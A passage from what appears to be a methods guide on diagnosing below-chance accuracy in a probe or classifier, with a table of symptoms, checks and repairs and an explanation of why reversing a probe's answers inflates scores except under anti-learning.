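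Trying several pipelines widens the range of scores further. Varoquaux ran almost 50 standard pipelines on brain scans after flipping the labels in half of the sessions, so that the expected accuracy was 50%. The scores ranged from 44% to 52% with all 12 sessions, but the best reached 71% with only four. A team that reports only its best pipeline should say how many it tried.

### From symptom to repair

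| Symptom | Check | Repair if the check confirms the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The score is close to 50% on clean folds | Compare it with runs that swap labels within pairs | Chance: collect more pairs before drawing a conclusion |
| A majority vote or source label scores below 50% | Give every fold the same label mix within each source | Distributional bias: stratify the folds or rebalance the training sets |
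| The score stays low after stratifying | Keep whole pairs together | Divided pairs: use a group split |
| The score is far below 50% on one source | Run length, wording and metadata through the same pipeline | Reversed shortcut: match the pairs on that feature and retrain |
| Training accuracy is high, but the score is below 50% on clean folds and new pairs | Add training data in stages | Anti-learning: collect more data or use features that suit the pattern |
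| The score is almost perfect | Try metadata alone, then withhold whole sources | Shortcut: remove the feature or balance it across labels |
| The label itself doesn't give 100% accuracy | Trace a few prompts through the code by hand | Coding error: fix it and restart the audit |

Several causes can be present at once, as in the worked audit, so the team should rerun the earlier checks after each repair.

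### Reversing the answers

Reversing every answer on the first day would have raised the team's score from 38% to 62%, but only by correcting for an effect of the folds, which don't exist after deployment. The probe was right 61% of the time when both members of each pair were in the same fold, so a reversed version would have been right on only 39% of similar new pairs.

Reversal can also make a useless probe look good, because trying both directions means using the test labels to choose between two models. If a team reverses the probe's answers whenever test accuracy is below 50%, a coin toss will appear to be 59% accurate on average with 20 independent prompts, and 53% accurate with 200.

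A reversed probe that relied on length would be right on most prompts from the fourth source but wrong on most from the other three.

Reversing the probe is defensible only under anti-learning, and only if the team uses Kowalczyk's method of deciding within each training set whether to reverse, with folds that keep pairs together. The team must also repeat that decision in every shuffled run, then test the reversed probe on new pairs that had no part in the decision.
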